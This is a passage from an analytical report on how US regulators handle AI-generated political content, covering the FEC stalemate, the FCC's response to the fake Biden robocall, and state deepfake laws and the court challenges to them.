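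Weissman had said that the draft resolved "a question that was never in doubt". This seems right, since hardly anyone had argued that forging a letter from the Orange County Democrats would be legal if a chatbot wrote it. The dispute was over whether showing an opponent saying invented words counts as posing as that opponent. The guidance does not mention such ads, but it defines the legal question as whether someone fraudulently claims to act for another candidate, which is closer to Cooksey's reading than to Public Citizen's. Weissman still thought the matter was open and promised to ask the FEC to find deepfakes unlawful as suitable examples appeared.

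The two Democrats behind the compromise were more positive about it. In *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024) wrote that it provided "sought-after clarity at a critical time". They also called it a small part of the solution and hoped that Congress would do more. They pointed out that foreign governments and other rogue actors were unlikely to obey a disclaimer rule, whoever wrote it.

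Cooksey thought a regulation would have been unwise even if the FEC had clear authority to issue one. He argued that the agency had no technical expertise in AI and that restrictions on campaign ads would run into constitutional protections for speech. He added that federal campaigns barely used AI and that the FEC had not yet considered any enforcement cases involving it. The Wesleyan Media Project's count for 2024 supports his claim that campaigns made little use of AI.

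Some of Cooksey's other evidence was weaker. To show that people could still recognise much AI content, he quoted Public Citizen's admission, in its July 2023 petition, that a careful viewer could spot the flaws in deepfakes. By the time he cited it, voice cloning had been on public sale for 20 months and several companies had released better video tools. He also argued that doctored images are nothing new in American politics. His example was a composite photograph that Senator Joseph McCarthy's staff circulated in 1950, in which Senator Millard Tydings appeared to be talking with a former Communist leader. People quickly recognised it as a fake, but Tydings still lost the election, so the example offers little reassurance, even though the photograph may not have caused his defeat.

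Weintraub believed that the FEC could have had a rule in place before November 2024 if it had reacted faster, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024). The 539 days between the first petition and the election were enough for two rounds of comments and several months of drafting. But four commissioners would have had to agree early on that they had the authority, and there is little sign that four ever did. By September 2024 it was too late anyway, because granting the petition would only have started work on a regulation.

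### The bills in Congress

Commissioners of both parties said that Congress should settle the matter. The Congressional Research Service listed 12 bills from the 2023–2024 Congress that proposed disclaimers, reporting requirements or bans.

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would have barred anyone from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI audio or video to influence a federal election. Unlike the first part of the fraud law, it would have covered outside groups as well as candidates. The REAL Political Advertisements Act would have required labels and left the FEC to define AI-generated content. Cooksey treated such bills as evidence that the agency lacked the power they would have given it. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a bill to clarify an existing power.

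In May 2024, the Senate Rules Committee approved a bill, S. 3875, that would have required disclaimers on certain AI-generated political ads. None of the 12 bills became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Bills lapse at the end of a Congress, so supporters had to introduce new ones. Broader election bills with some provisions on deepfakes had also lapsed in the previous Congress, after passing the House.

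In June 2024, Cooksey objected that a planned Federal Communications Commission rule on disclosing AI content in broadcast ads would intrude on the FEC's authority, but Weintraub supported the rule.

### An agency without a quorum

The four-vote requirement stays the same when seats are empty. By the spring of 2025, President Trump had fired Weintraub and two Republican commissioners had resigned. Dickerson's departure left three members, and the FEC has had no quorum since 30 April 2025, according to State and Federal Communications (2026). A third Republican, Trey Trainor, resigned that October, leaving only the Democrats Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum.

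The staff carried on with much of the routine work, reviewing campaigns' financial reports, taking in complaints and recommending which ones deserved an investigation. But the agency could not resolve enforcement cases, make rules or issue advisory opinions, according to *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary* (Broussard, 2026). An advisory opinion is the FEC's official answer to a campaign that asks whether a plan is legal. A candidate who wondered in 2026 whether a deepfake of an opponent would break the fraud law could not get one.

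The loss of the quorum undermined the 2024 decision more than a court challenge could have. The commissioners had chosen to decide cases one at a time instead of making a general rule, but too few of them remained to decide any. Public Citizen's plan to bring test cases also depended on a quorum. Meanwhile, advertisers spent far more on AI-generated ads than they had in 2024.

Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on 11 February 2026. The Senate Rules Committee did not hold a hearing on them until November, after the midterms, and approved them on a party-line vote on 1 December (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). Republicans had reason to finish quickly because Democrats were about to take control of the Senate.

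Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, expected the full Senate to vote on the evening of 7 December and thought confirmation likely. Before the vote, the reform group Issue One published a statement titled *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*. Confirmation would give the FEC four members, two from each party, so every decision would have to be unanimous. They would start with a backlog of more than 300 enforcement cases, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties.

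## The US Federal Communications Commission: fake-voice calls and political ads

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates telephone networks and broadcasters in the United States. It has five seats, so a full commission can't split evenly along party lines as the FEC did. In 2024 it issued a ruling 18 days after the fake Biden robocall and a final fine 249 days after the call. That year it also proposed that broadcasters announce AI content in political ads, but the proposal never got past the comment stage.

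### The New Hampshire call

Joe Biden's name was not on the ballot in New Hampshire's Democratic primary of 23 January 2024, and his supporters were asking people to write it in. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, wrote a script that urged Democrats to stay home. The Phillips campaign denied involvement.

The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs what happened next from emails, payment records and an interview with Kramer. On the Saturday before the vote, Kramer sent the script to the New Orleans magician, who used ElevenLabs' software to make two versions in Biden's voice and returned them that morning. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. The $1 the magician later mentioned was the cost of making the audio.

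Kramer told a calling company, Voice Broadcasting, to start at 6:15 on Sunday evening. By 7:12 it had placed 9,581 calls, some answered by people and some by machines, so the number of people who heard the message is unknown. The fake Biden used one of the president's favourite words, "malarkey", and told listeners to "save" their vote for November, falsely implying that voting in the primary would stop them from voting then.

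Kramer also faked, or "spoofed", the caller ID. He used the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was helping to run the write-in effort, and the message told people to ring that number if they wanted no more calls. The first confused voter rang at about 6:17 p.m. The former chair reported the message to the state attorney general's office on Monday morning and spent the time until the primary correcting it.

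Kramer has said that he wanted to warn the country about AI, but the order contains evidence against this. He told the magician that nobody could trace a spoofed call, and he admitted responsibility five weeks after the call, only after the magician had gone to the press.

### A ruling in 18 days

By 31 January, an industry group that traces illegal calls had identified Lingo Telecom as the first phone company in the chain. On 6 February the FCC ordered Lingo to stop putting unlawful robocalls onto the network. It also told the other American phone companies that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo failed to comply within 48 hours. This first enforcement step came 16 days after the call and relied on existing rules.

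Two days later the commissioners ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The ruling took effect at once.

The FCC had already done much of the work before the ruling. It opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls on 16 November 2023, 84 days before the ruling, and JD Supra, a legal commentary site, notes that the agency had already suggested this reading of the act in that inquiry. Jessica Rosenworcel, the Democrat who chaired the agency, publicly proposed the ruling on 31 January, according to Brownstein's *FCC Declares AI-Generated Calls Subject to TCPA*, so the last stage took about a week.

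The legal form also helped, because a declaratory ruling explains what an existing law means, and the FCC did not have to draft a new regulation and collect comments on it. No one seriously doubted the agency's authority over phone calls. Rosenworcel later contrasted the case with AI-altered pictures of Donald Trump that Ron DeSantis's campaign had circulated in 2023. She disliked those as well, but said that "what happened in New Hampshire involved a phone call".

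The ruling put AI-generated voices in robocalls under the same restrictions as other artificial or recorded voices. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that this is less than a ban, although the FCC (2024) called such voices "illegal" in its headline. A caller may use one to ring a mobile phone if the recipient has agreed beforehand. The act exempts recorded calls to home landlines unless they advertise something, so most political messages to landlines need no consent.

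The ruling therefore neither required disclosure nor banned AI voices. The question it settled mattered little for the Biden call, because the act covers any "artificial or prerecorded voice" and Kramer's message was a recording. The consent rule would have applied even if he had hired an impressionist. The FCC had already used the act against deceptive election calls made without AI. It fined two hoaxers, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, about $5.1 million for calls in 2020 that falsely told people in majority-Black areas that voting by mail could lead to arrest.

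The ruling matters more for software that talks to voters live, because there is no recording to regulate. Few campaigns could have used such software in early 2024, so the FCC may have been ahead of the technology on this point.

### Fines, an acquittal and a civil suit

| Date | Step | Days after the call | Law applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February 2024 | FCC orders Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls | 16 | Existing robocall rules |
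| 8 February 2024 | FCC rules that AI voices are "artificial" | 18 | 1991 consumer protection act |
| 23 May 2024 | FCC proposes fines of $6 million for Kramer and $2 million for Lingo | 123 | Caller ID laws and rules |
| 21 August 2024 | Lingo settles for $1 million | 213 | Caller ID rules |
| 26 September 2024 | FCC makes Kramer's fine final | 249 | 2009 caller ID act |
| 13 June 2025 | Jury acquits Kramer | 509 | New Hampshire election law |

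The FCC fined Kramer under the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which bans false caller information sent with intent to defraud or cause harm, so the fine did not depend on the February ruling. The agency treated the cloned voice as evidence of that intent and as a reason to increase the penalty. But the offence was using somebody else's phone number, and the FCC would have needed a different legal basis if Kramer had displayed his own.

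Investigators checked a sample of 3,000 of the 9,581 calls. The FCC fined Kramer $1,000 for each call in the sample, then doubled the total because the conduct was deliberate and serious. At the same rate, the fine for all the calls would have been about $19 million.

Most of the delay was procedural. The FCC must normally propose a fine and give the target a chance to respond before imposing it. All five commissioners approved the proposal in May (FCC 2024). Kramer confirmed by email the next day that he had received it, but never gave a substantive reply. The agency still took another 126 days to issue the final order, which it adopted 40 days before the presidential election. Nathan Simington, a Republican commissioner, dissented.

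Lingo's case concerned the digital signatures that American phone companies attach to calls to show how far they can vouch for the caller ID. Lingo had given Kramer's calls the highest rating, which made other companies less likely to suspect them. Besides paying the $1 million, Lingo agreed to check its customers more carefully.

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer separately, on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. He admitted in court that he had arranged the calls, but the jury acquitted him on every count (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). The defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant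 behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025). Both arguments depend on an odd feature of that primary and have little to do with AI, so the verdict doesn't show that a jury would acquit someone who did the same thing before an ordinary election.

The civil suit went better for the voters. The League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three individual voters sued Kramer and three companies in March 2024. The companies settled in 2025, and two of them, Voice Broadcasting and its sister company Life Corporation, acknowledged in a judgment published by the League of Women Voters (2025) that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters".

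Kramer never appeared, so later that year a federal court entered a default judgment against him. It found that he had broken the Voting Rights Act, the 1991 telephone act and two state laws. The court awarded the three voters damages and permanently barred Kramer from running deceptive AI robocalls anywhere in the country. The League of Women Voters called this a critical precedent. That may overstate its importance, because nobody argued the other side and a future defendant who appears in court could contest most of the same points.

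Kramer had 30 days to pay the FCC after it released its order at the end of September 2024. On the day of his acquittal he said he wouldn't pay, Ramer reports, and there is no public sign that he has paid since. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) says that illegal robocallers rarely pay their fines and that the FCC can't sue to collect them. It has to refer each case to the Justice Department, which often can't find the offender or has other priorities. Of nine cases that the FCC referred between January 2018 and November 2023, the department actively pursued two. It sometimes succeeds, and in 2024 it recovered $9.9 million from a man in Idaho over thousands of spoofed calls.

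In 2024, Kramer faced a $6 million fine and a possible prison sentence, which might have deterred other consultants from copying him. By the summer of 2025, he no longer faced prison and the fine looked hard to collect. Lingo's $1 million payment may be the better deterrent, because a phone company has a business to protect and can't ignore the agency that regulates it.

### A request to drop the consent rule

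On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative economic policy group, asked the FCC to let political callers use recorded or AI-generated voices in calls to mobile phones without the recipients' consent. FCC staff invited comments four days later. The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) set a final comment deadline of 19 October, which left the FCC 15 days to decide before the midterms.

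The petition would leave the 2024 ruling in place, since an AI voice would still count as artificial, but it would remove the ruling's main consequence for campaigns. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reports that callers would have to let people opt out and could call each person no more than three times in 30 days. The group says the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate. Its president, David McIntosh, argues that the FCC already allows automated calls to mobile phones about package deliveries and doctors' appointments, and that political speech deserves at least as much protection (ABC News, 2026).

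This free-speech argument is serious, but a delivery company has little reason to deceive people about their parcels. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three serving commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation". Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, was more worried about live conversations, in which an AI system could make false promises about a candidate or give voters incomplete information. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told the FCC that unwanted political calls are at least as disruptive as other unwanted calls.

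Kramer's call would still be illegal if the FCC granted the petition, which wouldn't change the ban on spoofing or the laws against voter intimidation. The change would mostly help callers who use their real numbers. Some of them might still mislead people, and voters and state officials would have to rely on laws narrower than a requirement to get consent before calling.

The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) listed the petition as pending on 20 October, and no ruling appears to have come before the vote. By then, the consent rule had stayed in place through a presidential election and a midterm campaign.

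Rosenworcel had wanted stricter rules. In 2024 the FCC also proposed that callers disclose an AI-generated voice at the start of a call. The Congressional Research Service lists a bill, still before Congress in May 2026, that would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human.

### The broadcast disclosure proposal

On 22 May 2024, the day before the FCC proposed Kramer's fine, Rosenworcel announced a plan for AI in political ads on television and radio. Stations would ask anyone buying time for a political ad whether it contained AI-generated content. If the buyer said yes, they would announce this on air and record it in the political advertising files they already keep for public inspection. The plan also covered cable and satellite companies when they aired their own programming.

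This disclosure rule would have applied to ads from both candidates and outside groups, including ads in state and local races. Its definition of AI-generated content included synthetic voices and actors in general, so an ad could have needed an announcement even if it contained no deepfake of a real person.

The commissioners voted 3–2 along party lines to propose the rule, and the FCC released the text on 25 July, 64 days after the announcement. The last comments were due on 19 September. That left 47 days before the election for staff to read them, commissioners to agree on a final text and several thousand stations to prepare for it.

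Brendan Carr, one of the two Republicans who voted no, objected that the comment period would still be open in September, when some states begin early voting. He thought it wrong to change the rules for political speech so close to an election. He was right about the timing, though waiting would have suited him anyway because he opposed the rule itself. But if the rule had arrived in mid-October, stations would have had to question advertisers about ads already on air, and a campaign might have lost days of airtime in a dispute over whether retouched footage counted as AI.

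The legal objections were harder to answer. Cooksey had complained that the plan intruded on the FEC's authority, and Carr argued that Congress had not given the FCC this power. Rosenworcel presented the proposal as an extension of disclosure practices that the agency had followed "for decades". Her argument has some merit, because broadcasters have long had to identify who pays for an ad. However, disclosing how the sponsor made the ad is a different requirement, and no statute clearly mentions it.

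The Supreme Court increased the legal risk from this gap on 28 June 2024, after the broadcast rule was announced but before its text was released. Its decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended the practice of judges deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The February ruling on robocalls would probably survive that change, because a cloned voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word, but the broadcast rule depended on a much broader reading of the statute.

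Carr also pointed out that the rule could not cover online ads, a gap the FCC couldn't close by drafting the rule differently. The same ad would carry a government-required notice on a local television station but none on a streaming service or social media, and viewers might take the missing notice as a sign that the online version was real.

All five commissioners had backed the February ruling. Carr and Simington voted differently when the agency moved from fraudulent phone calls, which neither party defends, to political ads, which account for most of both parties' spending.

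The FCC did not finish the rule before the 2024 election and has not adopted it since President Trump made Carr chairman in January 2025. Only one of the three serving commissioners was a Democrat in October 2026, so the proposal had no realistic chance. During the midterms, a television station could run Stacy Garrity's ad with the AI-generated Josh Shapiro, and FCC rules did not require it to tell viewers that the ad used AI.

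## US state deepfake laws and the courts

There is no new federal law or regulation on AI campaign ads, so American rules on political deepfakes have come mainly from the states. Two states had a law on political deepfakes at the 2020 election, and 31 did by the 2026 midterms. Federal judges have struck down three of these laws, two in California and one in Hawaii. A study of almost 13,000 candidates found no clear sign that the laws reduced the use of AI in campaigns.

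### From two states to 31

Texas enacted the first law in June 2019, and California followed in October. No other state enacted one until 2023, when Minnesota and Washington did so in May and Michigan in November. Another 15 states followed in 2024 before the presidential election. These dates come from Public Citizen's *Tracker*, which covers bills in every state.

| Federal election | States that had enacted a law |
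|---|---|
| November 2020 | 2 |
| November 2022 | 2 |
| November 2024 | 20 |
| November 2026 | 31 |

The figures up to 2024 are a count of the tracker's entries. The last figure is from *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, a July 2026 review by MultiState, a firm that monitors state legislation.

Other counts differ slightly. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* counts 28 states in January 2026, up from 21 a year earlier, but it seems to include Massachusetts, whose law expired on 1 February 2025. Massachusetts had enacted the law on 20 November 2024, 15 days after the presidential election. The state's House passed two replacement bills in February 2026, but both failed in July.

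State legislators had an advantage over the FEC and the FCC because nobody doubted their authority to make election law. Public Citizen reports that deepfake bills had bipartisan support in every state that passed one.

### Legislative calendars

Most of the bills that succeeded took only a few months. How soon a state acted depended more on when its legislature next met.

| State | Bill introduced | Enacted | In force |
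|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | January 2025 | March 2025 | 1 July 2025 |
| Montana | January 2025 | May 2025 | 1 October 2025 |
| Nevada | November 2024 | June 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| Vermont | January 2025 | March 2026 | 5 March 2026 |

The dates in the last column come from WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*.

The legislatures of Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years. When the fake Biden call went out in January 2024, their next sessions were a year away. All three states enacted disclosure laws in the first half of 2025. Montana's lawmakers took about four months to pass their bill and finished more than 15 months after the call.

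Legislatures that were already in session in early 2024 moved much faster. Idaho, Indiana, New Mexico, Oregon, Utah and Wisconsin enacted laws that March, about two months after the call. The call was not the only cause, since Wisconsin's legislators had introduced a bill on the subject in November 2023.

When a session ends before a bill is finished, the state may go through an election without a law. In Maryland, a bill passed the Senate in March 2024 and failed in the House in April. Another passed both chambers in 2025 but failed that April, presumably because the chambers had not agreed on one text. The bill that succeeded took four months, from January to May 2026. Vermont's legislature works in two-year sessions, so it could finish a bill in March 2026 that both chambers had passed by June 2025. Georgia also carries bills over from one year to the next, but a bill that had passed both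 chambers in March 2025 still failed in January 2026.

Governors caused some of the delay. Louisiana's governor vetoed two bills in June 2024, and the state did not enact a law until June 2026. Virginia's governor vetoed two in March 2025, and another attempt failed a year later.

Even a law enacted well before an election can take effect too late to cover the full period it regulates. Alabama enacted its deepfake law in May 2024 to cover the 90 days before a vote, but the law took effect on 1 October, when 55 of the 90 days before the presidential election had already passed.

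### Windows, labels and penalties

Most laws with a pre-election window set it at 90 days, according to MultiState. In some states, including Florida and New York, the law applies year-round. A short window restricts less speech but misses anything that appears before it opens. For the 2026 midterms, a 90-day window opened on 5 August and Texas's 30-day window on 4 October, long after the ads with the singing James Talarico had appeared.

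The penalties vary even more than the windows. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, list them for the laws enacted up to 2025, including these:

| State | Type of law | Period covered | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Prohibition | 30 days | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine |
| Minnesota | Prohibition | 90 days | Up to 90 days in jail and $1,000; up to five years and $10,000 for a second offence |
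| Mississippi | Disclosure | 90 days | Up to five years in prison and $10,000 |
| Wisconsin | Disclosure | All year | Up to $1,000 for each violation |
| Colorado | Disclosure | 60 days before primaries, 90 before general elections | At least 10 per cent of the money spent on advertising the deepfake |

Colorado's penalty is the only one here that grows with the campaign's spending. A sponsor that spent $620,000 on an unlabelled deepfake, roughly the Wesleyan Media Project's average for an AI ad, would be fined at least $62,000 in Colorado. In Wisconsin the maximum fine for a single violation is $1,000, which is very little for a Senate campaign.

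Colorado also requires the file's metadata, the hidden information stored with it, to show which tool made the deepfake and when.

MultiState lists Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas as the states that ban deceptive political deepfakes even when they are labelled, although Gueorguieva and colleagues classify Oregon's law as a disclosure law. Most state laws apply only to fakes realistic enough to convince a reasonable person. Many exempt satire, news organisations and platforms.

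States also differ on what the person spreading a deepfake has to know. In Minnesota, it is enough that the person "reasonably should know" the item is a deepfake. *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, quotes this wording from the statute. Hawaii's law required recklessness, and California's AB 2839 required malice.

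Gueorguieva and colleagues describe a lack of litigation under state deepfake laws, which leaves it unclear what uses of AI the laws cover. The best-known American prosecution over a political deepfake, New Hampshire's case against Steve Kramer, relied on older state laws.

The design of the laws may explain some of this. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* reported that in most of the states, the depicted candidate has to sue. A candidate three weeks from an election has more urgent things to do, and a lawsuit after the vote can't change the result. Election boards often lack the technical skill to look for violations themselves. The laws may also have deterred some deepfakes, which would leave no court record. Much of the litigation has instead come from people trying to overturn the laws.

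### California's ban on deceptive election media

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed three bills. AB 2355 required political committees to label AI-generated ads. AB 2839 banned people from maliciously distributing "materially deceptive" images, audio or video about candidates, election officials or voting equipment. The ban applied for 120 days before an election and, in some cases, for 60 days afterwards. AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content.

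| Date | Step | Days after signing |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2024 | Newsom signs AB 2839 and AB 2655; AB 2839 takes effect | 0 |
| 2 October 2024 | Judge blocks most of AB 2839 | 15 |
| 5 November 2024 | Presidential election | 49 |
| 5 August 2025 | Judge rules against AB 2655 | 322 |
| 29 August 2025 | Judge strikes down AB 2839 | 346 |
| 19 September 2025 | California appeals | 367 |
| 11 March 2026 | Challengers file their answers to the appeal | 540 |

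The lawsuit arose from a parody that Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted on 26 July 2024. In this fake Kamala Harris campaign ad, a cloned voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without the label. Newsom wrote that such a video should be illegal, and when he signed the bills, he wrote that he had just made it illegal. Kohls sued within minutes of the signing, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

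Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 on 2 October except for its part about audio, calling most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The satirical website The Babylon Bee and a third content creator later joined the case. Mendez gave his full reasons in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects political speech especially strongly. A law that restricts speech because of its content normally has to pass a test called strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that a less restrictive measure would not be enough. Both sides agreed that AB 2839 had to meet at least this standard.

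Mendez agreed with the state that political deepfakes put election integrity at risk, and he found that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. He mentioned the Biden robocall as one of the state's examples.

Mendez objected that the law punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes that would help one, which he called viewpoint discrimination. For example, the law could have prohibited a fake video of a candidate ignoring a drowning child, but not one of the same candidate saving the child. The law also treated speakers differently. It let candidates post labelled deepfakes of themselves and broadcasters air labelled ones, but gave other people no such general permission.

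California compared AB 2839 to existing limits on defamation and fraud. Mendez replied that those limits usually require actual harm, whereas AB 2839 covered anything "reasonably likely" to cause it. Defamation law also leaves lawsuits to the injured person, while under AB 2839 anyone who received a deceptive video could sue even people who had only reposted it.

Much of California's defence depended on the argument that the law did not cover obvious parody, because it would not seem authentic to a reasonable person. But the state had said earlier in the case that a voter could have thought the Harris video was real. When Mendez asked whether the law covered the video, the state's lawyer took no position. Mendez treated this as a sign that the law was too vague for people to know what was legal.

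The law exempted satire that looked real if it carried a label. The label had to be so large that it would often have filled the whole screen, and Mendez concluded that it "would kill the joke".

He suggested several less restrictive measures. California could limit the law to provable falsehoods about when, where or how to vote, or to speech that actually intimidates or obstructs voters. It could also allow only candidates who had been harmed to sue. A law limited to falsehoods about voting procedures would probably have covered the Biden robocall but very few of the attack ads of 2026.

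Mendez also pointed to fact-checking, including Community Notes, the system on X through which users add corrections to posts. The state had to prove that such measures would fail, and Mendez found that it had offered no substantial evidence, although its expert had testified that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to counter them. Fact-checking seems a weak response to a deepfake released two days before a vote, and a defamation suit would be even slower.

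*AI Restrictions in Political Ads* attributes the defeats in California and Hawaii to missing exemptions for satire. That explanation is too narrow for California, because Mendez also found that the law discriminated by viewpoint and speaker, which a satire exemption would not have fixed.

The final order protects only the plaintiffs from enforcement of AB 2839. Anyone else California pursued under the law could cite the same reasoning, so it is probably unusable in practice. The ruling does not cover AB 2355, which applies to political committees. Courts have generally been more willing to accept campaign finance disclosure requirements, so AB 2355 may be easier to defend, though Mendez took a strict view of compulsory labels in general.

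Other states still legislated after the ruling. In January 2026, the Vermont legislature's file on a deepfake bill included the decision by Mendez (2025) in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The state's disclosure law took effect seven weeks later.

### The platform law and Section 230

AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in California to give users a way to report deepfakes, respond to each report within 36 hours and remove some of the reported content within 72 hours. Platforms had to label other fakes. Candidates, officials and public prosecutors could sue a platform that failed to comply. The law was due to take effect in January 2025, but California agreed not to enforce it while the case continued.

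Mendez ruled against AB 2655 without deciding whether it violated free speech. He relied on Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post. Federal law overrides conflicting state law.

The parties disputed whether AB 2655 treated platforms as publishers. Mendez held that it did, because deciding whether to remove a post is a publisher's job. He compared adding a label to editing a post. The duty to handle reports existed only to support the removal and labelling duties, so he treated it the same way. Another part of Section 230 protects companies that give users tools for restricting objectionable material. He found that AB 2655 conflicted with this too, because a platform could face a lawsuit if officials thought its reporting tool was inadequate.

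*Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), filed by the owner of X, describes California's three main arguments on appeal. The first is that platforms would not be acting as publishers, because the law leaves them no choice about what to do with a reported deepfake. But their staff would still have to decide whether a reasonable person would believe each clip. In the 2026 elections, those decisions could have involved at least 866 candidates and an unknown number of elected officials.

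California also argues that the law does not require platforms to search for deepfakes. X disputes this and points out that, under the appeals court's earlier decisions, a duty to remove users' posts triggers Section 230 even without a duty to search. California's third argument is that platforms would face penalties for disobeying a statute, not for their editorial decisions. X convincingly replies that every statute creates a duty to obey it, so if this argument worked, Section 230 would hardly ever override a state law.

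The judgment protected X and the video site Rumble. California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service covered by Section 230, which left almost nobody for the law to regulate. The appeal seems to concern only AB 2655, so the state has apparently accepted its defeat on AB 2839. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled before the 2026 midterms.

### Hawaii and Minnesota

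Hawaii enacted its law, Act 191, in July 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the main provision, which banned the reckless distribution of deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. The Babylon Bee and a Hawaii resident sued on 4 June 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Satirical Babylon Bee Sues Over Hawaii Election Deepfake Law* (2025) reported.

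Judge Shanlyn Park struck the law down 240 days later, on 30 January 2026. Her reasoning resembled Mendez's. She found that the law discriminated by content and speaker and restricted protected political speech (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). Act 191 applied in even-numbered years from the first working day of February until the general election. Park ruled on the last working day before the 2026 period would have begun.

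Minnesota's ban has lasted much longer, even though it makes no exception for labelled deepfakes. The state enacted it in May 2023 and extended it in 2024 to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention. The 2024 changes also bar candidates convicted under the law from holding office.

Kohls challenged it on 27 September 2024, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. To show that free speech could not counter deepfakes, the state submitted testimony from an expert who had used ChatGPT, and the testimony cited a journal article that did not exist. The judge excluded the testimony, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

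On 10 January 2025 the judge nevertheless refused to block the law. She found that it did not cover Kohls's videos, because he had labelled them as parody. He therefore had no standing to sue, since federal courts only hear challenges to a law from people who face some real harm from it. Franson did have standing, because she had shared Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video, but she had waited 16 months to ask for an emergency order against a law she had voted for.

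An appeals court agreed on 9 February 2026. It said the delay undercut the "sense of urgency" such an order requires, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

X sued separately in 2025. That December the judge refused to rule early in its favour because X had not shown that the law could harm it (Weld, 2025, *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*). FindLaw noted that X's First Amendment claim could still go ahead. After the appeals court refused to rehear Kohls and Franson's case, the judge put it on hold for possible coordination with X's case.

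None of these rulings decided whether Minnesota's ban is constitutional. The ban remained enforceable through the 2024 and 2026 elections mainly because of who challenged it and when. Kohls used the same video to challenge both states' laws. He sued in California on the day its law took effect, and the state conceded that viewers might believe the video, but in Minnesota his parody label counted against him.

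### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could override all of the state laws with a single act. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his administration's policy.

When Maryland enacted its law in May 2026, the Trump administration and some Republicans in Congress were still trying to override state AI laws. Public Citizen objected in *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* that their proposals offered no meaningful federal protection in return. Public Citizen campaigns for the state laws, so its description is not neutral.

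Some members of Congress want a national rule instead. In October 2026 Shontel Brown, a Democratic congresswoman from Ohio, proposed requiring altered video or audio of a candidate to carry either the words "AI Disclaimer" or a symbol similar to the copyright sign. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, has affected a state deepfake law, California's AB 2655 of 2024, more directly than any of these efforts.

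### The study of 12,977 candidates

Gueorguieva and colleagues studied how much AI-generated content American candidates put out and whether state laws affected it. They identified 12,977 candidates for offices from mayor to US senator in elections from 2023 to 2025. They collected what they could find from campaign websites, X accounts and emails, about 30,000 pieces of text and 105,000 images in total.

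Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 7.6 per cent of the texts as wholly or partly AI-generated, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini flagged 6.1 per cent of the images.

The researchers combined the results into a score from 0 to 1 for each campaign. Text counts according to its length and degree of AI assistance, and images count as either AI or not. Suppose a campaign has ten texts with an average AI score of 0.04 and 30 images, six of them flagged as AI. The image score is 6/30, or 0.2. Texts make up a quarter of the items, so the campaign's score is 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.16.

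| Office | Average score, 2024 | Average score, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State house | 0.057 | 0.076 |
| State senate | 0.055 | 0.089 |
| US House | 0.062 | 0.135 |
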